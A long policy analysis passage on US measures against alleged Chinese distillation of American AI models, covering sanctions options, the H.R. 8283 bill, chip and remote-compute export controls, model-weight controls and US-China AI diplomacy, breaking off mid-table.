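The Entity List restricts what a company can receive from the United States, while blocking sanctions cut off nearly all of its dealings with Americans. The table shows how each would affect three kinds of company.

| Company | Entity List | Blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | Needs a licence for controlled American chips, software and technology | Also loses access to its American assets, customers and investors, and to most dollar payments |
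| American cloud provider | Must check customers' identity and ownership before supplying controlled items | Must also close the developer's accounts, freeze its money and stop paying it |
| American firm using the developer's open weights | Can keep using them, but may need a licence to send the developer technology | Can't pay the developer or sign a licence with it; the position of weights already downloaded is unclear |

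An Entity List designation would affect DeepSeek less than it would have a few years ago, because exporting the most advanced AI chips to any customer in China already requires a licence. DeepSeek would mainly lose easier access to less restricted equipment and software. The designation might not make it illegal to sell DeepSeek a model's answers, since it is doubtful that a chatbot's answer counts as an export of controlled technology. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve the company.

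Blocking sanctions would create much bigger problems for American firms than an Entity List designation. Suppose an American cloud company earns $50 million a year and sells access to Kimi K3 under an agreement with Moonshot, which Moonshot's licence requires for a company that size. If BIS put Moonshot on the Entity List, the cloud company could probably continue to sell access and pay Moonshot. Under blocking sanctions, it could not pay Moonshot, and selling access without an agreement would break the licence, so it would probably have to drop K3 and move its customers to another model.

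A small firm that downloaded an earlier Kimi model for free and runs it on its own servers may have no further dealings with Moonshot, so it could argue that it is not doing business with a sanctioned company. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", such as publications and films, and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked an attempt to ban TikTok. It is unclear whether the exemption covers model weights. Until a court or the Treasury decided, cautious companies might stop using the model even if the law allowed it.

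### Two proposals for going further

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues that better defences can't solve the problem alone, because distillation brings Chinese companies large benefits at little cost. It proposes raising that cost in stages. BIS would start by putting the responsible companies on the Entity List. If they continued, the President could use limited sanctions and then full blocking sanctions, and could extend these to the resellers.

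On this view, the optional sanctions in H.R. 8283 are an advantage. The President could delay them, or drop them if a company gave up its false accounts and made promises that the United States could verify, whereas automatic sanctions would leave nothing to bargain with. But a threat gives leverage only if the other side believes it, and the decision to hold back DeepSeek's listing made this one less believable. According to the article itself, new powers won't deter anyone until the government uses them or credibly threatens to.

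IAPS wants Congress to strengthen the bill with annual assessments for five years instead of three, a study of the legal barriers to cooperation between companies, and a clear right for agencies to share what they learn. It also proposes two larger changes.

The first would declare that every company the assessment identifies has engaged in significant trade-secret theft, which would let the government use an existing sanctions law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. This would avoid the serious legal difficulty that a model's ordinary answers probably contain no trade secret. Congress can write such a rule for sanctions, but the rule would treat a company that bought ordinary answers as though it had stolen a secret.

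The second bill would stop federal agencies from using any model developed by an "entity of concern", with exceptions for national security and research. IAPS presents this as a response to distillation, but the bill counts every company headquartered in China as an entity of concern, so the ban would also cover models from Chinese developers that never distilled anything. There may be security reasons for such a ban, but it would give Chinese companies no incentive to stop distilling, because it would apply to them either way.

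### Objections to penalties

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally supports H.R. 8283, objects that the bill defines extraction too broadly because it relies on companies' terms of service. A French start-up that trained a competing model on answers it had bought honestly from Anthropic would have broken only the terms of use, but the bill would still make it an entity of concern and put it on the public list. An American start-up that did the same would not be listed because the bill covers only foreign entities. An AI company could also change what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms. Congress could fix much of this by limiting the definition to extraction that uses false identities or evades access controls, which are the acts Anthropic's accusations describe.

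Another objection is that American companies that have done nothing wrong would be burdened. Industry groups have warned about the effect on cloud providers, and Just Security's author accepts the concern as legitimate. The House bill extends the Entity List vote to affiliates in which a listed company owns 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, so a cloud provider would have to trace the ownership of foreign customers through several holding companies. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee on China warn that users of open models can take months to replace a model built into other products. Just Security's author proposes transition periods and general licences to limit the disruption. A general licence for weights that firms had already downloaded would protect most American users without sending the Chinese developer any money.

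Penalties may also fail to deter distillation, though Z.AI's case is weak evidence of this. Z.AI had been on the Entity List for about 17 months when, according to Anthropic, it began its campaign against Claude. The House committees add that in September 2026 an American AI developer found Z.AI's newest open-weight model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks, so the listing evidently did not stop Z.AI from making strong models. But BIS had not listed Z.AI for distillation, so giving up distillation would not have got it off the list, and once listed it had less to lose. Removal also takes a unanimous vote of the review committee, which makes it hard for the United States to promise to delist a firm in return for good behaviour.

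Blocking sanctions would be a stronger deterrent, particularly for a company that depends on foreign investors. Losing investors like those who bought MiniMax's shares in Hong Kong would cost such a company far more than paying list price for Claude's answers. Sanctions on Alibaba would be much harder to impose, because it has a large international business and American shareholders. But if the government punished only the start-ups, Alibaba, the biggest alleged distiller, would have little reason to stop.

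Penalties on particular companies, such as sanctions on Moonshot, also can't remove capabilities that have already spread to other developers. Just Security cites research suggesting that other Chinese developers pick up distilled capabilities from published techniques and open weights, so a developer could benefit without ever having had a Claude account.

The last objection is that the American companies that report distillation compete with the companies they accuse and hold most of the evidence. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the House bill, describes distillation as a loophole in chip controls, but penalising a company for using that loophole still requires proof. Just Security's author hopes the official assessment will provide a record that doesn't depend on corporate disclosures. The government could add intelligence and reseller records that no single AI company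 has. However, the bill lets officials infer the purpose of queries partly from their timing relative to another model's development. As in MiniMax's case, that timing is weak evidence on its own. The bill's provisions on the assessment don't give accused companies a right to reply. They also forbid the government to publish an American company's confidential information without permission, so outsiders might see a company's name on the list but not the records used to justify listing it.

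The author also expects the assessment to show what role distillation plays in each Chinese company's development. The bill calls for information on methods and consequences, but does not expressly require an estimate of how much any model improved. Congress could add that requirement and let accused companies submit training records in their defence. The impossible dates and nonexistent models in the September advisory are a good reason to require outside review before the government publishes any list.

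## Export controls on chips, rented computing and model weights

A Chinese AI company can't buy Nvidia's best chips without an American licence. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre abroad has also needed a licence to rent the company large numbers of these chips. But no general export rule stops the company from sending questions to Claude or GPT. If it gets past the provider's own checks, it can continuously use an American company's chips through these models without a licence.

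### What counts as an export

BIS controls goods, software and technology. Shipping a chip abroad is an export, and so is sending a program abroad or letting someone there download it. Running a program on an American server for a foreign user is not an export, as long as the user can't download it and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position through several BIS opinions. In 2009 BIS decided that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The alert concludes that the November rule narrows this position without overturning it.

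Claude is a clear case of hosted software. A customer in Shanghai sends a question, Anthropic's servers do the calculations, and only text goes back. The text could in principle contain controlled technology, such as detailed instructions for making advanced chips, but most of what distillers collect is ordinary mathematics, code and reasoning, which no export rule covers.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Wise (2026), but it had not become law by mid-November. Its supporters were mainly thinking of rented chips. A closed model on an American server might also qualify as a controlled item, and if so, BIS could write a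 rule on API access.

The American Action Forum (2026), a think tank, reports that the administration limited foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026, and interprets this as a sign that export controls are expanding to cover AI systems. The November rule, however, removed the only standing control on models.

### Chips since 2022

American policy on chips has changed direction several times.

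| Date | US decision | Effect on Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts chips that combine high speed with fast links to other chips | Nvidia can't sell the H100 and designs the H800, with slower links |
| November 2023 | Drops the test of link speed and looks at computing power | Nvidia can't sell the H800 and designs the much weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Sales stop |
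| July and August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 for 15 percent of the revenue | Nvidia may sell it again |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Agrees to consider licences for the H200 | Nvidia may apply to sell a far stronger chip |

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP but more and faster memory. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,400. Eight months after stopping sales of the H20 to China, the administration agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the computing power.

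President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the US would allow H200 sales to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Under the rule that followed, BIS reviews applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, while Nvidia's newer B200, from its Blackwell generation, exceeds both, with a TPP of around 36,000. The rule also caps shipments to China at half the volume that American customers receive.

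BIS (2026) kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a developer in Beijing may have a better chance of getting H200 chips at home than through its own subsidiary in Singapore. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that such subsidiaries have needed chip licences since November 2023, and that BIS confirmed this in May 2026 after some doubt. Until November 2026, however, the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a local data centre.

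*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the technology policy institute IST, argued that Washington was sending mixed signals because it reopened H200 sales in the same month that Congress moved to restrict cloud access. The defence bill that Congress was about to consider in early December contained further limits on chips and chipmaking equipment.

### The November rule

In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency calls its new control "a logical extension" of the existing ones. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Subsidiaries of such companies count too. (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips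 abroad*, describes the data centres as being in the embargoed countries, but what matters is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.)

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

With B200s, the limit is about 333 chips. If a Malaysian data centre rents 600 H100s to a Chinese developer, the total is about 9.5 million units, which doesn't trigger the rule. Renting the developer another 200 would raise the total to about 12.6 million, and the data centre would need a licence. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out, the requirement applies even if the chips arrived years earlier for another purpose, and even if the present owner had no part in the original export.

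The data centre's operator can't avoid the limit by putting 400 of the chips in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand and running them as one system. BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", meaning those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

The table applies the rules to two chips. A Malaysian data centre may need a separate licence to import the chips.

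| How a Chinese company gets the chips | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys them for use in China | BIS decides case by case | BIS presumes denial |
| Buys them through a subsidiary in Malaysia | BIS presumes denial | BIS presumes denial |
| Rents 300 in one Malaysian data centre | No licence for the rental | No licence for the rental |
| Rents 700 in one Malaysian data centre | No licence for the rental | Licence, decided case by case |

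Data centre operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. They also have to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, much as Anthropic must under its own ban. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on a social network, are exempt. This could be hard to police, because a company that rents thousands of chips to recommend videos could also train a language model on them without the operator noticing.

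Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are due monthly. One case behind these concerns is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It has also supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Any diversion would have been illegal under the old rules, but the rentals were generally thought lawful. The November rule makes assertions about the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

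### What 760 chips can do

The limit applies to how many chips a company uses at once, not how long it uses them. The next table shows how long 760 H100s would need for several jobs. The estimates use the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for its H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have slower links between chips.

| Job | Chip-hours | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final tuning | 5,000 | 7 hours |
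| One pass over 39 billion tokens of a teacher's answers | 7,000 | 9 hours |
| R1's reasoning training, with its examples | 147,000 | 8 days |
| V3's entire training | 2,788,000 | 5 months |
| A model trained with 10²⁶ operations | 81 million | 12 years |

The second row uses the lower estimate for the amount of text in MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 0.26 percent of the text used in V3's main training, so training a model of V3's size on it once should take about 0.26 percent of the chip-hours. The last row is based on the efficiency of V3's main training, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token.

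The November rule therefore makes it much harder to train a frontier model from scratch on rented chips, but it leaves plenty of computing for distillation. A Chinese company could fine-tune a model on millions of Claude's answers in a day without anyone needing a licence for the rental.

The company might also rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres. This would be a poor way to do the main training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, because separate groups of chips can write and check answers to different problems. If the company coordinated the work itself, BIS might argue that the data centres were linked, and the definition is open to dispute. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

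### The control on closed model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS also put model weights on its control list. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The entry excluded closed models that were less powerful than the best open ones. It also excluded published weights, so it would not have stopped anyone from downloading Llama.

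Under the rule, an American company could have needed a licence to store a copy of such a model in a foreign data centre. A related provision covered some weights produced abroad with American chips. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The control remained in the regulations without effect for 18 months. According to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), the November rule removed both the control and the definition of "model weights".

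Even strict enforcement of this control would not have stopped distillation, because it applied to copies of the weights and a distiller never receives one. The control would usually not have covered the student model either. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about one-thirtieth of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and DeepSeek published the model's weights in any case.

The control would also have missed many of the models it was meant to protect. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Many took "considerably less", according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos,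 may still have exceeded the threshold.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar lesson for domestic regulation. In his view, a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for rules on large developers, though V3 would fall below that too.

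Removing the export control on model weights probably makes little difference to theft. Someone who breaks into Anthropic's servers to copy Claude would not apply for an export licence, and is already breaking laws on hacking and trade secrets. The control mattered more for deliberate transfers, for example to a foreign partner with poor security. Companies now have more freedom to make those transfers.

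### Whether distillation weakens chip controls

The think tank IAPS argues that distillation lets Chinese companies get around chip controls, because copying an ability takes less computing than developing it. It also says that chips help distillers work on a larger scale and use the answers they collect, so it wants BIS to consider distillation when deciding on chip exports.

Anthropic agrees that distillation undermines the controls but argues that it also strengthens the case for them. In February 2026 the company wrote that "executing this extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips". Taken literally, this is doubtful. Sending questions to Claude takes only an ordinary computer and an internet connection, because Anthropic's chips generate the answers, and training a model on those answers in a single pass takes few chip-hours. A company needs chips much more before and after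 distillation, to train the base model that will learn from the answers, to continue with reinforcement learning and to serve customers.

A simple model can show how both claims might be true:

effective computing = m × C

Suppose an American laboratory has 10 units of computing and a Chinese company has 1. If distillation triples the value of the Chinese company's computing, the company can work as though it had 3 units, and the American advantage shrinks from tenfold to a little over threefold, as the evasion argument holds. But if stricter controls then halve the Chinese company's computing, its effective computing also halves, from 3 units to 1.5. Each chip it loses reduces its effective computing by three times as much as it would have without distillation, which supports Anthropic's argument.

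The result changes if a shortage of chips makes companies distil more. Suppose m rises from 2 to 3 when C falls from 1 unit to 0.5. Effective computing then falls from 2 units to 1.5, a drop of only a quarter, although the controls have halved the company's chips. Nobody has measured how m responds to shortages. Under either assumption, the best policy is to restrict both chips and unauthorized distillation, because success with one makes the other more effective.

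Anthropic also argues that people wrongly treat fast Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on copied abilities, but it has not shown how much. Smuggling also makes the controls harder to judge. IAPS cites a report that DeepSeek trained V4 in China on Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell there. If the report is right, V4 shows what a company can do when it evades the controls, but is weak evidence of what well-enforced controls would achieve. The reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot don't show whether the controls work either, because Anthropic's safeguards and the November rule came so close together that either could have caused them.

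### The case for keeping a lead

Anthropic wants export controls to maintain America's lead in AI. In February it warned that authoritarian governments could use frontier models for hacking, disinformation and mass surveillance, and that models distilled from American ones would probably lack their safeguards. BIS gives similar reasons for the November rule and adds weapons development. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, defended the controls before a Senate committee in June as a way to preserve American technological, economic and security advantages (Feith 2026).

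A lead could also give American companies time for safety work. In his December article, Kaplan responds to an OpenAI proposal that laboratories adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor AI. He has reservations about the proposed measure but supports working on shared measures. A company whose nearest Chinese rival is eight months behind can pause for three months and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead by taking the same pause if the rival were only one month behind.

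One drawback of chip controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips. When Nvidia can't sell to Alibaba, Huawei gains a customer and the money to improve its products. But China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, a 2014 government policy aimed for a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030. Controls may speed up that effort, but selling H200s would not end it. For the next few years, the controls will probably hold back Chinese AI companies more than they help them, because Chinese factories still can't make comparable chips in quantity. That could change if those factories catch up.

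American suppliers also lose sales. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion after the administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025. That was roughly 2 percent of its revenue for the fiscal year, which Gayed puts at $215.94 billion. The loss is easier to bear while other customers want every chip Nvidia can make. Makers of chipmaking equipment are more exposed, and an article from the Asia Society warns that the controls will "cripple" them. It quotes a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, which found that export controls impose significant costs on the companies whose technology they are meant to protect. If equipment makers earn less, they will have less to spend on research, and America's lead in equipment could eventually shrink.

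A policy of staying ahead may also speed up the race it is supposed to make safer. If Chinese officials believe the United States wants to keep their country permanently behind, they have a reason to spend more on AI and to distrust proposals for common limits. American companies can cite the same rivalry when asked to slow down. The safety argument therefore depends on what the companies do with their lead. Eight months gained through export controls won't make AI safer if American laboratories use them to train the next model as fast as they can. But lifting the controls would narrow the gap, which could make it even harder for either side to pause.

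Anthropic has a commercial interest in these controls. Moonshot and Z.AI sell coding models that compete with Claude at lower prices, and chip controls limit how many customers they can serve. Unlike Nvidia, Anthropic loses no chip sales to the controls. Nvidia's arguments for selling to China also match its own interests. Anthropic has accepted some disadvantages, too. Its ban on Chinese-owned customers gave up revenue, and McCandlish expects the 10²⁵ threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. These disadvantages suggest that the company is sincere about security, but they don't make its claims about distillation easier to check. The argument for chip controls doesn't depend on those claims, because a shortage of computing would hold back Chinese developers even if none of them had ever used Claude.

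## How the dispute has changed relations between the two countries

Chinese officials treat the distillation charges and the chip controls as one policy, which they say aims to keep computing power and the best models under American control. They have threatened to retaliate if the United States punishes Chinese AI companies. Yet in 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI risks, and publicly they have kept distillation almost entirely out of those talks.

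### The Chinese case

The Chinese Commerce Ministry responded to the joint advisory on 9 September, a day after its release. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said the accusations had no basis in fact or law and called distillation "a common practice for mutual learning among AI models". The ministry said that American companies also use distillation and that some have disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale.

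In the full Chinese text, carried in CCTV News' *商务部回应美方所谓AI蒸馏指控* (2026), the ministry also argues that distillation helps developing countries share in AI's benefits. It objects that the United States tied the interests of a few companies to national security by having security agencies issue the advisory. It accuses some American AI companies of abusing a dominant position by writing broad regional bans into their user agreements. It calls these bans *bawang tiaokuan* ("overlord clauses"), a Chinese expression for unfair terms that a strong party imposes on a weak one.

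The ministry did not mention false accounts or resellers, though it could have argued that evading an unfair ban is not a serious wrong. Its reply is therefore much stronger against the claim that distillation is theft than against the claim that Chinese companies lied to get access.

Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) made a longer version of the Chinese case in May. It points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built two well-known early models, Alpaca and Vicuna, from the output of GPT models, but only Chinese companies that do the same are accused of theft. It also suggests that American companies make these charges to get government protection, because a company may spend billions of dollars on one training run and lose its advantage if a rival can get similar abilities cheaply.

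The comparison with Alpaca is fair on technique, but Stanford's team limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade competing models. The other main example in the Fudan analysis is weaker. The maker of Cursor, an American coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and developers found out from an internal name in the API's responses. The company disclosed too little, but it was adapting weights that Moonshot had published, so it didn't need false accounts or Kimi's answers.

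The analysis argues that American accusers overestimate what distillation contributes, because a company can't copy a model's architecture from its answers. But it also predicts that American countermeasures will make the late stages of training more expensive and leave a shortage of high-quality synthetic data. That would happen only if Chinese developers got a good deal of such data from American models. It predicts that the shortage will eventually push them to innovate more, which is close to what Western sceptics expect.

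The Commerce Ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies under the pretext of distillation, but didn't name any. Rare earths are an obvious candidate, since American manufacturers depend on Chinese supplies. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that in September the two governments were still working on American complaints about shortages. The United States has not yet penalised a company for distillation, so nobody knows how far China would go.

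### The January policy on AI in manufacturing

In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a package of policies for spreading AI through manufacturing. The package includes guidance that supports model training, fine-tuning and distillation, AsiaOne reports. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but don't instruct companies to distil American models.

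Encouraging distillation makes sense even if no American model is involved. A factory that wants a camera to spot faulty parts needs a small model that runs on cheap hardware. Its engineers can distil one from Qwen or DeepSeek, and because they have the larger model's weights, they can train on its full output probabilities instead of only its text. The policy is therefore poor evidence of a state plan to copy Claude or GPT. But it does give the technique official backing, which a company already distilling Claude might take as a sign that regulators wouldn't object.

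The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that trained a Qwen model on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers waiting for others to make breakthroughs.

### From the April cable to the Shenzhen summit

In April 2026 the State Department sent a cable telling diplomats around the world to warn their counterparts about Chinese companies' efforts to steal intellectual property from American AI laboratories, according to a Reuters report cited in the Fudan analysis. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. Other governments could help because much of the disguised access runs through offices and resellers in third countries.

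Direct contacts between the two governments then went as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Reported result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Probably an agreement in principle to hold official talks on AI |
| July | US Commerce officials and Chinese regulators, Chengdu | Americans raise distillation; no concrete commitments |
| 20 September | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, New York | US proposes an alert system for AI incidents |
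| 23–25 September | Trump and Xi, Washington | A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Statements in favour of human control |

(The entry for May is an inference. On 9 September the Commerce Ministry said the two leaders had already agreed to hold a dialogue, and Beijing was their only meeting of the year until then.)

The Chengdu meeting is the only one of these at which officials are known to have discussed distillation. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft. But a model's ordinary answers probably don't belong to the company that runs the model, so Chinese regulators could honor that offer without acting against most of what the Americans complained about.

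The September talks dealt with accidents and misuse. Bessent wanted to discuss runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip controls out of the New York meeting.

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) gives an example of the danger, taken from a CNN report. In the spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed that the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. CNN published its report two days before the New York talks, and the Huxiu article suggests on that basis that the incident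 led to the new channel. Neither government has confirmed a connection.

The agreement leaves the most important terms open. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the official Chinese list in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) calls it AI throughout.

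The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, Xinhua reported.

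In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three subjects for the November round of AI talks, none of them distillation: a shared way of grading risks, rules for reporting incidents, and participation by more countries.

It also doesn't appear in either side's account of the Shenzhen summit. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

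If Bessent is right, the understanding goes beyond the one Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account doesn't mention military AI, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety, which neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentions.

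On the public evidence, the summit produced a shared principle about human control but settled nothing about distillation, chips or access to American models. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

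Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they may decide the future of their trade truce. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new American chip rule could strain the improved relationship. Sanctions on a company like Moonshot would add to that strain, which gives the administration a reason to delay them.

### China's own restrictions

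China also restricts what its companies may sell, and the best-known case is Manus. Chinese engineers founded the company, which makes AI agents, and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities began reviewing the sale in January 2026, reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review, and blocked the sale in April.

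Chinese officials refused to treat Manus as Singaporean because its founders and technology came from China. Their reasoning resembles Anthropic's ownership rule, which doesn't treat a Singapore studio as Singaporean if its owner is in Shenzhen. Moving to Singapore now gives a start-up with Chinese founders less protection from restrictions on either side. It may lose access to Claude if Chinese investors own most of it, and it may be unable to sell itself to an American company even if they don't.

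In 2020 China added algorithms that recommend content to individual users to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. China's controls don't stop companies from publishing model weights, so DeepSeek can release its models worldwide, even though Manus can't sell itself to Meta. Chinese officials may see open models as a way to gain influence abroad, but see no such benefit in losing a company and its engineers.

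Chinese companies have also bought few of the Nvidia chips that the United States now lets them apply for. Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips.

China also limits the use of American models. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must meet content requirements, and many must pass a security assessment and register their models. Regulators have not approved ChatGPT or Claude, and China's internet filters block both. The rules don't apply to companies that use AI only internally, so a ByteDance engineer who uses Claude to fix code may be violating Anthropic's terms but not the Chinese rules.

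China's own approval rules weaken the Commerce Ministry's complaint about regional bans. Even if Anthropic dropped its ban, it couldn't offer Claude to the Chinese public without official approval. The complaint is stronger for business customers, because Chinese rules give them more freedom to use foreign models.

### Contact between developers

Researchers in the two countries still meet and read each other's work. Nathan Lambert and Brand visited several Chinese laboratories in the spring of 2026, and DeepSeek described in detail how it trained V4. But the accusations have given both sides reasons to disclose less.

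American companies now guard their models' reasoning closely, which also keeps it from honest researchers. In China, a published paper can become evidence of distillation. Reuters based its account of Chinese distillation largely on such documents, several of which named the American model. Careful researchers might now leave out the model's name, and if many do, outsiders will know less about distillation even if it has not declined.

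Open releases have continued, but with more conditions. The tighter licences and the shift towards closed models that ChinaTalk described have mainly commercial causes rather than political ones, but they matter for safety. American and British government testers examined GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 without relying on the developers' own hosted services. If the next models are closed, testers will need the companies' cooperation while American officials are accusing those companies of theft.

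The dispute has also changed the Frontier Model Forum, which its founders set up to work on safety research and good practice. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using it to share information about Chinese distillers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Fudan analysis. No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, and inviting one would now be awkward.

Two researchers named Yao Shunyu illustrate the effect on hiring. One left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China were about 40 percent of his reason for leaving. The other left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Neither case proves a trend, and a researcher may move for money or more interesting work. But Chinese-born researchers make up a large part of the staff at American laboratories, so a company that describes China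 as an adversary risks losing people it needs.

Official talks on safety have moved in the opposite direction. After conversations with people in the field, including a former OpenAI engineer and participants in unofficial US-China talks, Yuyuan Tantian judged the prospects for cooperation better than they had been a few months earlier. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that his state could start before the federal government. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would affect companies much more directly than a hotline between governments, and would be harder to agree on, because a safety test that delays one country's models helps the other's.

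### A possible bargain on account fraud

The two governments are unlikely to agree on whether distillation is legitimate, but they might agree that nobody should get access to a model by lying about who they are. China already has a similar rule. Its revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses to use fraud or bypass technical protections to obtain data that other businesses lawfully hold. It is unclear whether a model's answers count as such data, or whether an American company that doesn't serve China could rely on the law.

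A bargain might contain four commitments:

| Commitment | Made by | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
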